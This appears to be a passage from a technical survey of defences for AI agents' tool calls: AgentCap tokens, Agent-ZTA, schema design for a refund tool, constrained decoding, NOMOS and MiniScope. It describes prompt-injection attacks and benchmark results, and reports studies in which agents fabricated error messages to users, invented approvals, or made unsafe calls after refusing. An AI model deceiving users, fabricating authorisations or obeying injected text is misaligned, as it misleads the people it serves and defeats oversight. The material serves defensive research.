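Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, a November paper from Virginia Tech, check for cancellation at every call. Their software, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes a call and picks a purpose from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine checks the call and, if it passes, signs a token for that action, resource and session.
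3. A gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, remaining calls and possible cancellation, and then forwards the call to the tool.

In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one payment. The policy engine also checks where the recipient's name came from. The payment can go ahead if the user's request names the recipient, but the engine refuses it if the name appears only in an untrusted document. This is a working version of the record of text origins that Surapani and colleagues wanted.

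The policy engine can also refuse to issue a token that would give a session two permissions the policy doesn't allow together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe this as a ban on holding both at once. If the ban ends when a 30-second token expires, it is weaker than Muruaga's history, because an agent could then get permission to send what it read a minute earlier.

An agent can delegate its token to a helper. The helper's child token must name the same action and resource as the parent token, cannot last longer or permit more calls, and must allow fewer further delegations. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call a request for anything wider "malformed, not merely denied". A wider child token is invalid data, so no policy setting can approve it. As with an AAT, though, the protection depends on comparing the child token with its parent.

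The gateway works back from the last token in the chain to the root, checking every signature and limit and looking for cancelled tokens. It never relies on an earlier check. If a user cancels the orchestrating agent's token, the next call by any of its helpers fails, even if nobody has cancelled the helpers' own tokens.

AgentCap can also cancel tokens automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every refused or suspicious call multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its write permissions after the second and all its permissions after the third. Each normal call raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1.

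False alarms could disrupt payments under these settings. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single false alarm lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal money could still stop payments by getting the agent to attempt forbidden calls.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models, on 949 attacks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent:

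| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User's tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

In these tests the models could ignore the injected instructions, so fewer attacks succeeded without a defence than in Muruaga's tests. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either needed only a misleading written answer, which involves no tool, or used arguments and data fields that the policy had left unprotected. Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points.

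Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies before the tests and did not adjust them afterwards, which makes the results more credible. But they based the policies on the benchmark's own descriptions of the users' tasks. A company cannot list every task in advance, so AgentCap would probably refuse more legitimate work in real use than it did in the tests.

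The benchmarks provide little evidence about delegation or cancellation. In separate small scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session. Checking a chain with three levels of delegation took 0.15 milliseconds, which is too short to include a request to a distant server. A company with gateways in several countries would also have to deliver each cancellation to all of them, and the tests do not measure how long that takes.

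### Agent-ZTA: when an agent in the chain is compromised

Cancelling a token also cuts off every helper below it, including helpers whose work is still safe. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes a more selective response. (Asadullah Khan is not the Khan who wrote *Token Budgets*.) Suppose a user delegates a job to agent A, A delegates part of it to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write a database. A monitoring system then reports a problem with A. C's token is still valid, but C may be following instructions from an attacker.

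Agent-ZTA leaves C's token alone and reduces what C can do with it:

usable permissions = delegated permissions ∩ permissions that the policy allows in present conditions

In Khan and Syed's example, the enforcement point refuses C's writes once the report arrives but still permits its reads, because the policy considers A's condition only for writing. The enforcement point also refuses writes if A's status is missing or out of date. When A recovers, C can write again without a new token.

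Reports can affect agents further up the chain too. If C reads a malicious web page, the policy can put that branch of the job into "jail" mode, which might let C read only approved diagnostic material. The enforcement point also reassesses B's requests that depend on C's work, while B's unrelated tasks continue. Jail mode only restricts permissions, so a company that wants to isolate C's process from the rest of the computer also needs a sandbox.

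Agent-ZTA depends on another system to detect the compromise. The enforcement point keeps permitting C's writes if that system misses the compromise, and blocks legitimate writes if it raises a false alarm. The design cannot stop an operation that has already begun. Khan and Syed give worked examples but no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how much damage the design would prevent or how much work it would interrupt.

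### Offline checking or immediate cancellation

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), the July draft that builds on OAuth token exchange, gives up offline checking in return for fast cancellation. A server issues every child token, stores the user's real credentials and makes each call on the agent's behalf. When a user cancels a token, the draft requires the server to stop accepting it within one second and all its descendants within five. Sweeney recommends that tokens last 15 minutes and allows an hour at most.

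With this change, the token that its user cancelled after five minutes would last one more second instead of 25 more minutes. But whenever the server is down, every agent that depends on it stops. The server also holds many users' credentials, so a successful attack on it could do more harm than the theft of one agent's token.

A bank would probably prefer Sweeney's approach because its agents can make payments that are hard to reverse, and it may already send their calls through its own servers. Offline checking is better for an agent on a ship or in a warehouse with an unreliable connection, or for a company that accepts agents from many other companies and does not want to contact each issuer. A company can choose by type of action, such as checking reads of public documents offline and payments online.

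Shorter-lived tokens are a compromise. If tokens last one minute, a cancelled token stays usable for at most a minute, even if it is checked offline. But each agent then has to contact the issuer every minute, so it cannot keep working through a longer outage.

Revoking an agent's authority quickly helps most when the misuse is spread over many calls. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with a single call.

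## A refund tool: writing a schema that leaves out forbidden states

A programmer can sometimes prevent a harmful call by designing a tool that has no valid input for requesting it. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. A manager must approve every refund, no refund may exceed $500, and the shop accepts only three reasons: a duplicate charge, a damaged item or an item that never arrived.

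### Twelve records, three of which make sense

The shop's database holds a record of each refund. A programmer in a hurry might give the record a status and two optional fields, one for the manager who approved the refund and one for the bank's payment number. In the simplified notation below, a question mark means a field may be missing, and a record can have only the fields shown.

```
Refund = {
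  status: "requested" | "approved" | "paid"
  approver?: text
  payment?: text
}
```

The status has three possible values and each optional field is either present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Three of them make sense:

| Status | Neither field | Approver only | Payment number only | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| requested | **Valid** | Approved, but still marked as a request | Paid without approval | Paid, but still marked as a request |
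| approved | Approved by nobody | **Valid** | Paid, with no approver | Paid, but not marked as paid |
| paid | No approver and no payment | No trace of the payment | Paid, with no approver | **Valid** |

Every program that reads these records has to look out for the other nine. A tagged union removes them. It is a type made of named alternatives, each with only the fields that belong to it:

```
Refund =
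  | { status: "requested" }
  | { status: "approved", approver: text }
  | { status: "paid", approver: text, payment: text }
```

The status is the tag, and it determines which other fields the record has. A paid refund without an approver has no valid form.

The union requires an approver but doesn't prevent the text from being blank. Oracle's Java team, writing on Inside Java, recommends enforcing as many rules as possible with types and the rest in the constructor, the code that creates a record. Their example constructor rejects a book with a blank title. The shop's constructor could reject a blank approver the same way.

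### Operations that exist only in certain states

The union controls what a refund can look like. The shop also wants to control what programs can do with a refund at each stage, for which programmers use typestate, a design in which an operation exists only for values in certain states. The shop gives each status its own type and defines two operations:

```
approve: Requested, manager → Approved
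pay:     Approved → Paid
```

No operation turns a requested refund directly into a paid one. If a programmer writes code that pays a requested refund, the compiler reports an error before the program runs. Inside Java has a similar example. Its registration process takes an unregistered user and returns a registered one with an email address, and its newsletter program accepts only registered users.

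Rémi Louf of .txt, a company that sells software for controlling model output, applies the idea to coding agents. Louf, in *The control layer for AI*, describes a `commit` tool that accepts a changed file only together with a passing test result for that same file. Another tool opens only files that an earlier search returned, so the agent can't pass it an invented path. (TACIT, a system that checks an agent's code before running it, uses types to track permissions.)

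Typestate alone doesn't prevent the shop from paying twice. A program could keep its copy of the approved refund and call `pay` on it twice. The Rust compiler can forbid this reuse, as it does in Khan's budget library, but only within one program. Two programs might each load the same approved refund from the database and pay it, so the database must also let only one of them claim it.

An agent's call reaches the shop as text, which has no such types. *Parse, don't validate*, a 2019 essay by the programmer Alexis King, gives the usual advice for this situation. A validator returns yes or no and leaves the text unchanged, so any later code depends on somebody having run the check. King defines a parser as a function that takes less structured input and produces more structured output. In the shop, a parser would turn the agent's text into a `Requested` refund or an error. If all the later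 code accepts only `Requested` refunds, and only the parser can create one from a call, no programmer can forget the check.

### Narrowing the tool call

The agent issues refunds through a tool called `issue_refund`. Its arguments follow this schema, written in JSON Schema, the most common language for describing tool arguments:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order":    { "type": "string" },
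    "amount":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500 },
    "reason":   { "enum": ["duplicate", "damaged", "undelivered"] },
    "approver": { "type": "string" },
    "note":     { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order", "amount", "reason", "approver", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The amount is a whole number of dollars up to 500, and the reason comes from a fixed list. The last line forbids any field not in the schema. The tool always sends the money back to the card that paid for the order, and the schema has no field for a bank account, so a scammer who takes over the agent through prompt injection can't redirect a refund to an account they choose. Leaving out that field may well protect the shop more than the limit on the amount does, because the agent could get round the limit by issuing several refunds.

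### Constrained decoding, step by step

The shop can check a call after the model has written it, or use constrained decoding to block invalid text as the model writes. OpenAI began to accept developers' own schemas for constrained decoding in August 2024, when it published *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding works as follows:

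1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar, which determines what text may come next at any point.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token it knows.
3. The software works out which tokens the grammar permits at this point.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks one of the permitted tokens, moves to the next point in the grammar and repeats steps 2 to 5 until the call is complete.

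Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let A be the set of permitted tokens. The new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over all s in A, if t is in A

p′(t) = 0 if t is not in A

Suppose a customer wants money back because the price of a lamp fell the day after they bought it. None of the shop's three reasons fits. The table treats each reason as a single token and uses invented probabilities:

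| Next token | Model's probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| `price_drop` | 0.70 | 0 |
| `damaged` | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| `duplicate` | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| `undelivered` | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All other tokens | 0.20 | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.10, so the software multiplies each token's probability by ten. This raises the probability of `damaged` from 6% to 60%. The shop will probably end up with a valid record that lists a lamp in perfect condition as damaged.

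The $500 limit on the amount can also cause errors. Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time and is about to request $900. The grammar permits a 9 because the number could still become 95, and the model then writes 0. Any third digit would take the amount over 500, so the grammar forces the number to end there. The agent therefore requests $90, which isn't the amount the customer wanted.

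### Checking after the model has finished

With validation after generation, the host would read the $900 request, refuse it and return an error. The model could then ask a manager or explain the limit to the customer, and the shop would have a record of the attempt. This takes an extra call to the model, and Louf objects that such retries are slow and expensive. He also argues that checking afterwards means only that the model probably "will not" break the schema, whereas blocking tokens means it "cannot". He is right about the form of the output, but for a limit on money, an error message seems better than a silent change to the amount.

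The payment service should still validate every call, because it receives only the finished text, which doesn't show whether constrained decoding was on or whether the call came from the shop's agent.

### Which rules OpenAI and Anthropic enforce

A rule in a schema restricts the model's writing only if the provider supports that rule. In their current documentation, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the two companies differ on the shop's $500 limit:

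| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The reason comes from a fixed list | Enforced | Enforced, except for capital letters |
| No extra fields | Enforced, and developers must include the rule | Enforced, and developers must include the rule |
| The amount is between 1 and 500 | Enforced, except in models that a customer has trained further | Not enforced during generation |
| Some fields are optional | Not allowed, though a field may accept an empty value | Up to 24 optional fields in a request |
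| Tagged unions | Allowed inside a field, but not as the whole schema | Up to 16 fields with alternative types in a request |

Anthropic's servers reject a schema that contains `maximum`. Most of Anthropic's helper code for structured replies therefore removes the limit before sending the schema and adds the text `{maximum: 500}` to the field's description. The limit is then only an instruction to the model. Some of the helpers check the finished reply against the original schema, but one for TypeScript doesn't. A developer who sees `maximum` in the source code could easily assume the model can't exceed it.

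Anthropic's *Strict tool use* shows a way around this in a flight search example, which limits the number of passengers by listing the integers from 1 to 10. The shop could list ten refund amounts from $50 to $500, but few customers are owed exactly one of those. It would do better to let the schema accept any amount and have the payment service check it.

The exception for capitalization matters less. Anthropic warns that a model may return a listed value with different capitalization, usually after a space, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing values. The shop's reasons are single lowercase words, which should avoid most of these mismatches.

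Both companies also say the output may break the schema if the model writes a refusal instead of the data for safety reasons, or reaches its length limit before finishing. The shop's program has to check for both cases before it uses the output.

Constrained decoding takes some time to set up. Anthropic compiles a schema into a grammar the first time a developer uses it, keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and gives up on any schema that takes longer than 180 seconds to compile. A busy shop that used one schema for all its customers would rarely notice the delay. But if the shop tried to prevent refunds on other people's orders by giving each customer a separate schema that lists only their orders, each customer's first request would have to wait for a new grammar. Those schemas would also contain customers' data. Anthropic warns developers not to put patients' health information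 in schemas because it stores them separately from conversations and with less protection.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. OpenAI says a model will always try to fit the schema, even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may make things up to do so. It suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

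The following call meets every rule in the shop's schema:

```
{ "order": "48213", "amount": 400, "reason": "damaged",
  "approver": "Dana Reyes", "note": "Sorry about the lamp!" }
```

Order 48213 may belong to a different customer. Dana Reyes may know nothing about the refund, or may not exist. The note is harmless, but its field accepts any text, including another customer's address, a link to a fraudulent website or an instruction to the next agent that reads the record. Louf, whose own product is in this area, also concedes that "a perfectly shaped object" can still describe an illegal discount.

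The shop can check the order number by looking it up. The host has a record of which customer is logged in, so the payment service can reject any order that belongs to someone else. A credential limited to that customer's orders would have the same effect. The note is even easier to restrict, since the shop can remove the field or let the model choose from a few messages that a person has written.

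The approver's name is a harder problem, because the model may fill in whatever text seems likely to be accepted. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested for this and other kinds of unsafe call in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts for simulated tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in three versions: a plain chat, a conversation in which the model had tools, and a conversation with tools and extra pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls. For tools that require an authorisation, such as an `approval_ticket`, some of the rules count a call as unsafe if the field is missing or empty, or if it contains text such as "skip_approval". A schema that requires only a string would accept "skip_approval".

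Once they had tools, the five models made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. Under extra pressure, the range was 10% to 66%. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, but in the same turn it called the tool with the option for protected health information (`include_phi`) switched on.

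Gupta and colleagues give no separate figure for approval fields, so the study doesn't show how often models invent an approval. They tested fairly small open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and today's best models may behave better. The prompts for the versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed as well as the setting. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's stated reluctance. Explicit safety instructions reduced the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. If the tool had no `include_phi` option, none of the five models could have made that particular call.

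A rule that searches for "skip_approval" also can't detect a plausible lie such as "Dana Reyes". That name would pass even if the rule compared it with a list of the shop's managers, because an agent may well have seen a real manager's name in an email.

### Replacing the name with a signed approval

The shop can solve this by asking the model for something it can't make up. It removes the `approver` field and adds one called `approval`, which holds a message signed by a separate approval service:

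1. The agent asks the approval service for permission to refund $400 on order 48213.
2. The service looks up the order itself and displays the customer, the item and the amount to a manager. It doesn't rely on the agent's summary.
3. If the manager agrees, the service writes a short message with the order, the amount, the manager's name, an expiry time and a random identifier. It signs the message with a private key that the agent has no access to.
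4. The agent puts the signed message in the `approval` field and calls `issue_refund`.
5. The payment service checks the signature with the approval service's public key. It compares the order and the amount with those in the call, confirms that nobody has used the identifier before, and pays.

The model can still write any text in the field, but step 5 will reject both invented text and a genuine approval for another order. The approval works much like the discharge that Birgisson and colleagues designed for macaroons, except that it needs no secret shared with the payment service.

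This design combines the two techniques. In the program's types, `pay` requires an approval, and only the code that verifies signatures can create one. This prevents programmers from writing code that pays a refund without checking the signature. The signature is still needed to ensure that the approval is genuine, because a required field alone would accept any name, such as "Dana Reyes".

Models sometimes make mistakes when copying long strings of random characters. The host could store the signed message and attach it to the call, so the model never has to handle it.

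A signed approval proves that someone with access to the manager's screen agreed to the refund, but the lamp may not have been damaged, and a manager on the fortieth request of the afternoon may not have looked carefully. An agent with access to the manager's account could also approve its own refunds, so the manager needs a login that the agent can't use.

### When no honest answer fits

The form still has no reason that fits the customer with the cheaper lamp. If the agent must help and fill in the form, but may not say that the form doesn't fit, it cannot follow all three rules honestly. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies how a model behaves under rules that conflict like this.

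The three researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, began with something they found by accident while testing a banking agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and needed a one-time password before it could show any billing information. When a user without one threatened that "the LLM connection will die", the agent answered with a fake Python error message, though no such error had occurred in the system. It did so twice more when the user pressed it, and went back to normal once the user offered to supply a password.

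They then built an experiment around the same model. A controller blocked the agent from the step the customer wanted, such as viewing a bill, and a second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. The researchers ran the experiment at nine levels of pressure. At the higher levels, they changed the prompt to remove the agent's honest options. Level 5, for example, took away the billing data and added a check for whether the agent had dropped its role as a bank employee. Level 7 also forbade the agent to take back anything it had said.

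| Pressure | Conversation turns | Turns with a fabricated excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 to 4 | 420 | 0 |
| Level 5, four long sessions | 240 | 14 |
| Level 7, four long sessions | 240 | 71 |

At the lower levels, the agent suggested other departments, admitted to being an AI or leaked private data. At level 4 it began to mention "audit restrictions" that were not in its prompt, which Rodríguez and colleagues treat as a borderline case. At level 5 it told a customer that a hand-off between two computer systems was running late, though the prompt mentioned only a loading screen. Six of the eight long sessions, all run under the same conditions, included at least one such invention.

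Correct information helped only if it came early. In six single trials, the researchers gave the agent the customer's real balance partway through the conversation. The agent used the balance when it had not yet invented anything, and partly used it after one invented excuse. In the other four trials, the agent had already invented two or more excuses, and it ignored the balance and kept up its false story.

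The study covers only one model, which is now old, in a small number of sessions. Rodríguez and colleagues call the fabrication spontaneous, but from level 2 the prompt permitted "plausible explanations" and from level 3 it hinted at this kind of excuse. This wording can't be the whole cause, since the agent invented nothing at levels 2 and 3, but it may have contributed at the higher levels. The researchers didn't test schemas or constrained decoding, but they have two plausible suspicions about them. They suspect that if a schema keeps an invented error code out of the output, the model may put the invention in the explanation around it, and that a validator that returns an error and prompts the model to try again encourages inventions that pass validation.

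The researchers tried the agent in five roles at the bank, and at level 5 it made up excuses in four of them. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal manner allowed it to refuse honestly by saying things like "I am not authorised to comment". The other roles had no similar way to refuse, which is particularly useful for tool designers to know.

A schema should therefore contain a valid way to decline and a valid way to ask. The shop could let the agent choose among three kinds of reply:

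```
Reply =
  | { action: "refund", order: text, amount: number,
      reason: ..., approval: text }
  | { action: "ask", question: text }
  | { action: "hand_over",
      why: "reason not listed" | "over the limit" | "other" }
```

Under OpenAI's rules this union would have to go inside a field, or the shop could make each alternative a separate tool.

The order of the fields matters because, with constrained decoding, a model that has already written "refund" can't go back and choose "hand_over" if no reason fits. The list of reasons should therefore include an option such as `not_listed`, which the payment service treats as a request for a person to take over. In the lamp example, most of the probability that the model gave to `price_drop` could then go to `not_listed` rather than to a reason that doesn't fit.

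Error messages need the same care. If the payment service returns "refunds over $500 need the finance team", the agent can pass that on to the customer. If it returns only "error", the agent has to guess at the reason and may get it wrong.

If handing a case to a person is easy, an agent may hand over cases it could have settled. The shop can check its records to see how often this happens and adjust the instructions. Unnecessary handovers waste some of a person's time, but that is a small loss compared with a database full of lamps wrongly recorded as damaged.

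### When the shop's rules change

Businesses often change their rules, and a restrictive schema has to change with them. If the shop raises its limit to $750, somebody has to update the tool's schema, the types in the program, the agent's instructions and the payment service. If they forget the schema, the agent can't offer some customers the refunds they are owed, and if they forget the payment service, the agent promises refunds that then fail. OpenAI recommends generating the schema from the program's types, or adding an automatic test that flags when one changes without the other.

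Old records cause more trouble than new limits. Suppose the shop started requiring approval in 2025. Its refunds from 2024 have payment numbers but no approvers, so they don't fit any alternative in the tagged union. A programmer loading them into the new database on a deadline might enter "unknown" or "system" as the approver, creating the false data that the union was supposed to prevent. It is better to add a fourth alternative, such as `paid_before_approvals`, which only the loading program can create.

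The rules may also change while an agent is in the middle of a job. The agent may then still have the old schema and give a refund reason that the shop has removed. The payment service has to either accept both versions for a while or reject requests that use the old one, with an instruction to fetch the new schema.

The schema also excludes legitimate cases that nobody foresaw. A customer's card may have expired, so the money has to go somewhere else. A bank may split one refund into two payments, so the record needs two payment numbers. The shop may decide that refunds under $20 are not worth a manager's time. Each exception needs a new alternative in the union. A good compiler will list every place in the program that doesn't yet handle the new alternative, but a programmer still has to decide what to do in each.

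Until then, staff and agents will be tempted to use the nearest valid option. If "damaged" is the quickest way to get a deserving customer their money, more lamps will be recorded as damaged. A sudden increase in one reason, or in handovers, is a sign that the schema no longer matches the business.

The shop can reduce this work by using the types to encode only rules that are unlikely to change. For example, a paid refund will always have a payment of some kind, and a request will never be the same as an approval. The shop may change the $500 limit every season, so that rule is easier to maintain in a policy that the enforcement point reads at each call. Systems such as NOMOS and MiniScope derive an agent's limits from policies and tasks.

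## NOMOS and MiniScope: deriving an agent's limits from policies and tasks

Tokens and schemas enforce limits, but choosing those limits is a separate task. An airline may have pages of rules for its staff, but not in a form that an enforcement point can check. A user who asks an agent to tidy a calendar hasn't chosen any permissions. NOMOS derives such limits from an organisation's written policy, MiniScope from the agent's plan for a task, and Progent from the user's request.

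### From a policy sentence to a rule

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026), a paper from the company Corners, describes software that turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. Each rule specifies some tools and a condition. A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks the tools while the condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks them until it is true.

One airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS turns it into this rule, shown here in simplified form:

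```
type:      prohibition
tool:      update_reservation_flights
condition: cabin_is_basic_economy
```

Suppose a customer asks to move a flight to Tuesday. The agent looks up the reservation, and the enforcement point records from the result that the cabin is basic economy. When the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the enforcement point finds the condition true, refuses the call and returns an error containing the policy sentence. The agent can then explain the rule to the customer.

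The enforcement point records facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so if injected text leads the model to write that a supervisor has approved the change, the claim has no effect.

Now suppose the agent calls the tool without looking up the reservation, so nothing about the cabin is on record. The two kinds of rule then behave differently:

| Recorded fact | Prohibition: block if the cabin is basic economy | Precondition: allow only if the customer has confirmed |
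|---|---|---|
| Condition true | Blocked | Allowed |
| Condition false | Allowed | Blocked |
| Nothing recorded | Allowed | Blocked |

NOMOS prefers preconditions to prohibitions for policy clauses about confirmation and authorisation, because a precondition blocks a call unless there is evidence to allow it, whereas a prohibition allows the call unless there is evidence to block it. The airline could also rewrite its prohibition as a precondition that the record must show a cabin other than basic economy, which would force the agent to look up each reservation first.

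Yu and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests on the simulated Slack workspace in AgentDojo. A rule against unknown recipients checked an argument called `recipient`, but NOMOS had attached the rule to tools with no such argument, so it never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. An added check replaced the rule's condition with a broader one that covers any channel, user or web address the user hasn't named. No attack succeeded after that, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

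### How many of the rules work

NOMOS uses a language model only to prepare the rules. It splits the policy into clauses, and the model matches each clause to tools and to a condition from a fixed list that a person wrote for that business. NOMOS does this five times and keeps the rules that appear in most runs. Ordinary code then looks for rules that cannot work.

With gemma-4-26B, a small open model, 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop had such defects. One shop rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have started. After repairs and deduplication, NOMOS kept ten airline rules and five shop rules. In a separate run without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function.

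A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy, as the basic economy rule does. The airline lets basic economy customers change cabin if they keep their flights, but `update_reservation_flights` makes both kinds of change, so the rule blocks both. The 15 sampled refusals under this rule were all attempts to change only the cabin. At least four were false refusals, and most of the others involved questions about price that the rule doesn't cover. The hand-written airline rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same mistake. The airline could fix it by splitting the tool into one that changes flights and one that changes cabins.

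NOMOS looks for rules that work but block the wrong thing by replaying recorded conversations and counting the calls each rule would have refused in conversations that ended well. In a telephone company's policy, it found a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company should send one. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 such calls.

### Violations stopped and work blocked

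Yu and colleagues tested the airline and shop rules on τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that has to follow a company's policy. They counted how many of the agent's changes to the company's data broke a separate, hand-written set of rules:

| Business and agent's model | Changes that broke the rules, without → with NOMOS | Tasks completed, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
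| Airline, gemma-4-26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Shop, gemma-4-26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Airline, Llama-3.3-70B | 86.9% → 7.1% | 22.8% → 46.8% |

Many of the violations were changes made without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" can count as confirmation for several changes, Gemma's violation rate for the airline without NOMOS falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, and NOMOS still reduces it to 2.6%. The two differences in completed tasks with Gemma may be due to chance.

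The large improvement with Llama is less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from leaving bookings alone when the right answer was to refuse. With NOMOS, the agent completed the task in 117 of 250 conversations but made only 28 changes in total, so it must have changed nothing in at least 89 of its successes.

The rules also cover only part of each policy. NOMOS found candidate rules in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Of the 40 violations that remained at the shop, 26 were of clauses that NOMOS had no rule for.

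AgentDojo comes without written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each of its four settings. The results with gemma-4-26B were:

| Setting | Successful attacks, without → with NOMOS | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

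Most of the lost work occurs because the rules mainly block actions on people, files and addresses that the user didn't name. In the Slack setting, users often ask an agent to read something and act on what it finds. Prompt injections also rely on the agent acting on what it reads, so a rule based only on who named the target can't distinguish them from the user's task.

The zero for banking also leaves out attacks in which the account holder lost money. The rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent an injected payment to one of these people instead of the attacker. With Llama this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, for a total of $41,250. The benchmark counts these attacks as failures because the attacker received nothing.

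Checking a call takes about three microseconds and no model, so NOMOS costs almost nothing to run once the rules exist.

### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

A personal assistant that works with someone's email and calendar usually has no written policy. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a December paper from Berkeley and IBM, starts instead from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already offer. Each scope permits a set of calls, and MiniScope places one scope above another in a hierarchy if it permits all the same calls and more. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` permits fewer calls than `events.public.readonly`.

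Several scopes may permit the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 calls. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x(s) be 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if not, and let cost(s) be the number of calls that s permits. It then finds the selection that

minimises Σ cost(s) · x(s), summed over all scopes s

such that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan

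Suppose a plan needs two calls. One scope permits both, along with ten others, for a total of 12. Two narrower scopes each cover one of the needed calls, and they permit 5 and 3 calls respectively. MiniScope selects the narrower pair because their total of 8 is less than 12.

Counting calls is a crude measure of risk. By this measure, a scope that permits only deletion is less risky than one that permits five kinds of reading, and two scopes that permit the same calls on different data, such as public events and the user's own events, are equally risky. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best selection is unique. If two selections tie, the user may prefer one of them for reasons the count leaves out. MiniScope does accept measures other than the call count.

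A session runs as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs beyond those the user has already granted.
3. The user allows the new scopes once, for this session or always, or refuses them.
4. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the real credentials.

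In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the agent gets permission to read the mailbox. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, and the user refuses. This works only if the user reads the request carefully, since the agent does need a new permission to send the reply. If the user had already granted full access, MiniScope would have allowed the deletion without asking. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks, which stay within granted scopes.

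The MiniScope paper measures how small the selected permissions were, but not how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks agents completed. It uses invented requests for ten real applications to compare MiniScope's selections with those of language models asked to choose the fewest permissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as MiniScope 70–83% of the time, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so 20–34% of the time. The comparison uses MiniScope's own measure of permission size, which favours MiniScope. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

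The evidence from real products is more persuasive. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that permitted 50 kinds of call, when 32 would have covered its advertised tools. The extra calls included changing and deleting email. Zhu and colleagues found six such connections in ChatGPT and Claude.

For tasks across several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Asking GPT-5 to choose the permissions instead increased it to 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents per request. MiniScope burdens users more by asking for confirmation than by adding delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits.

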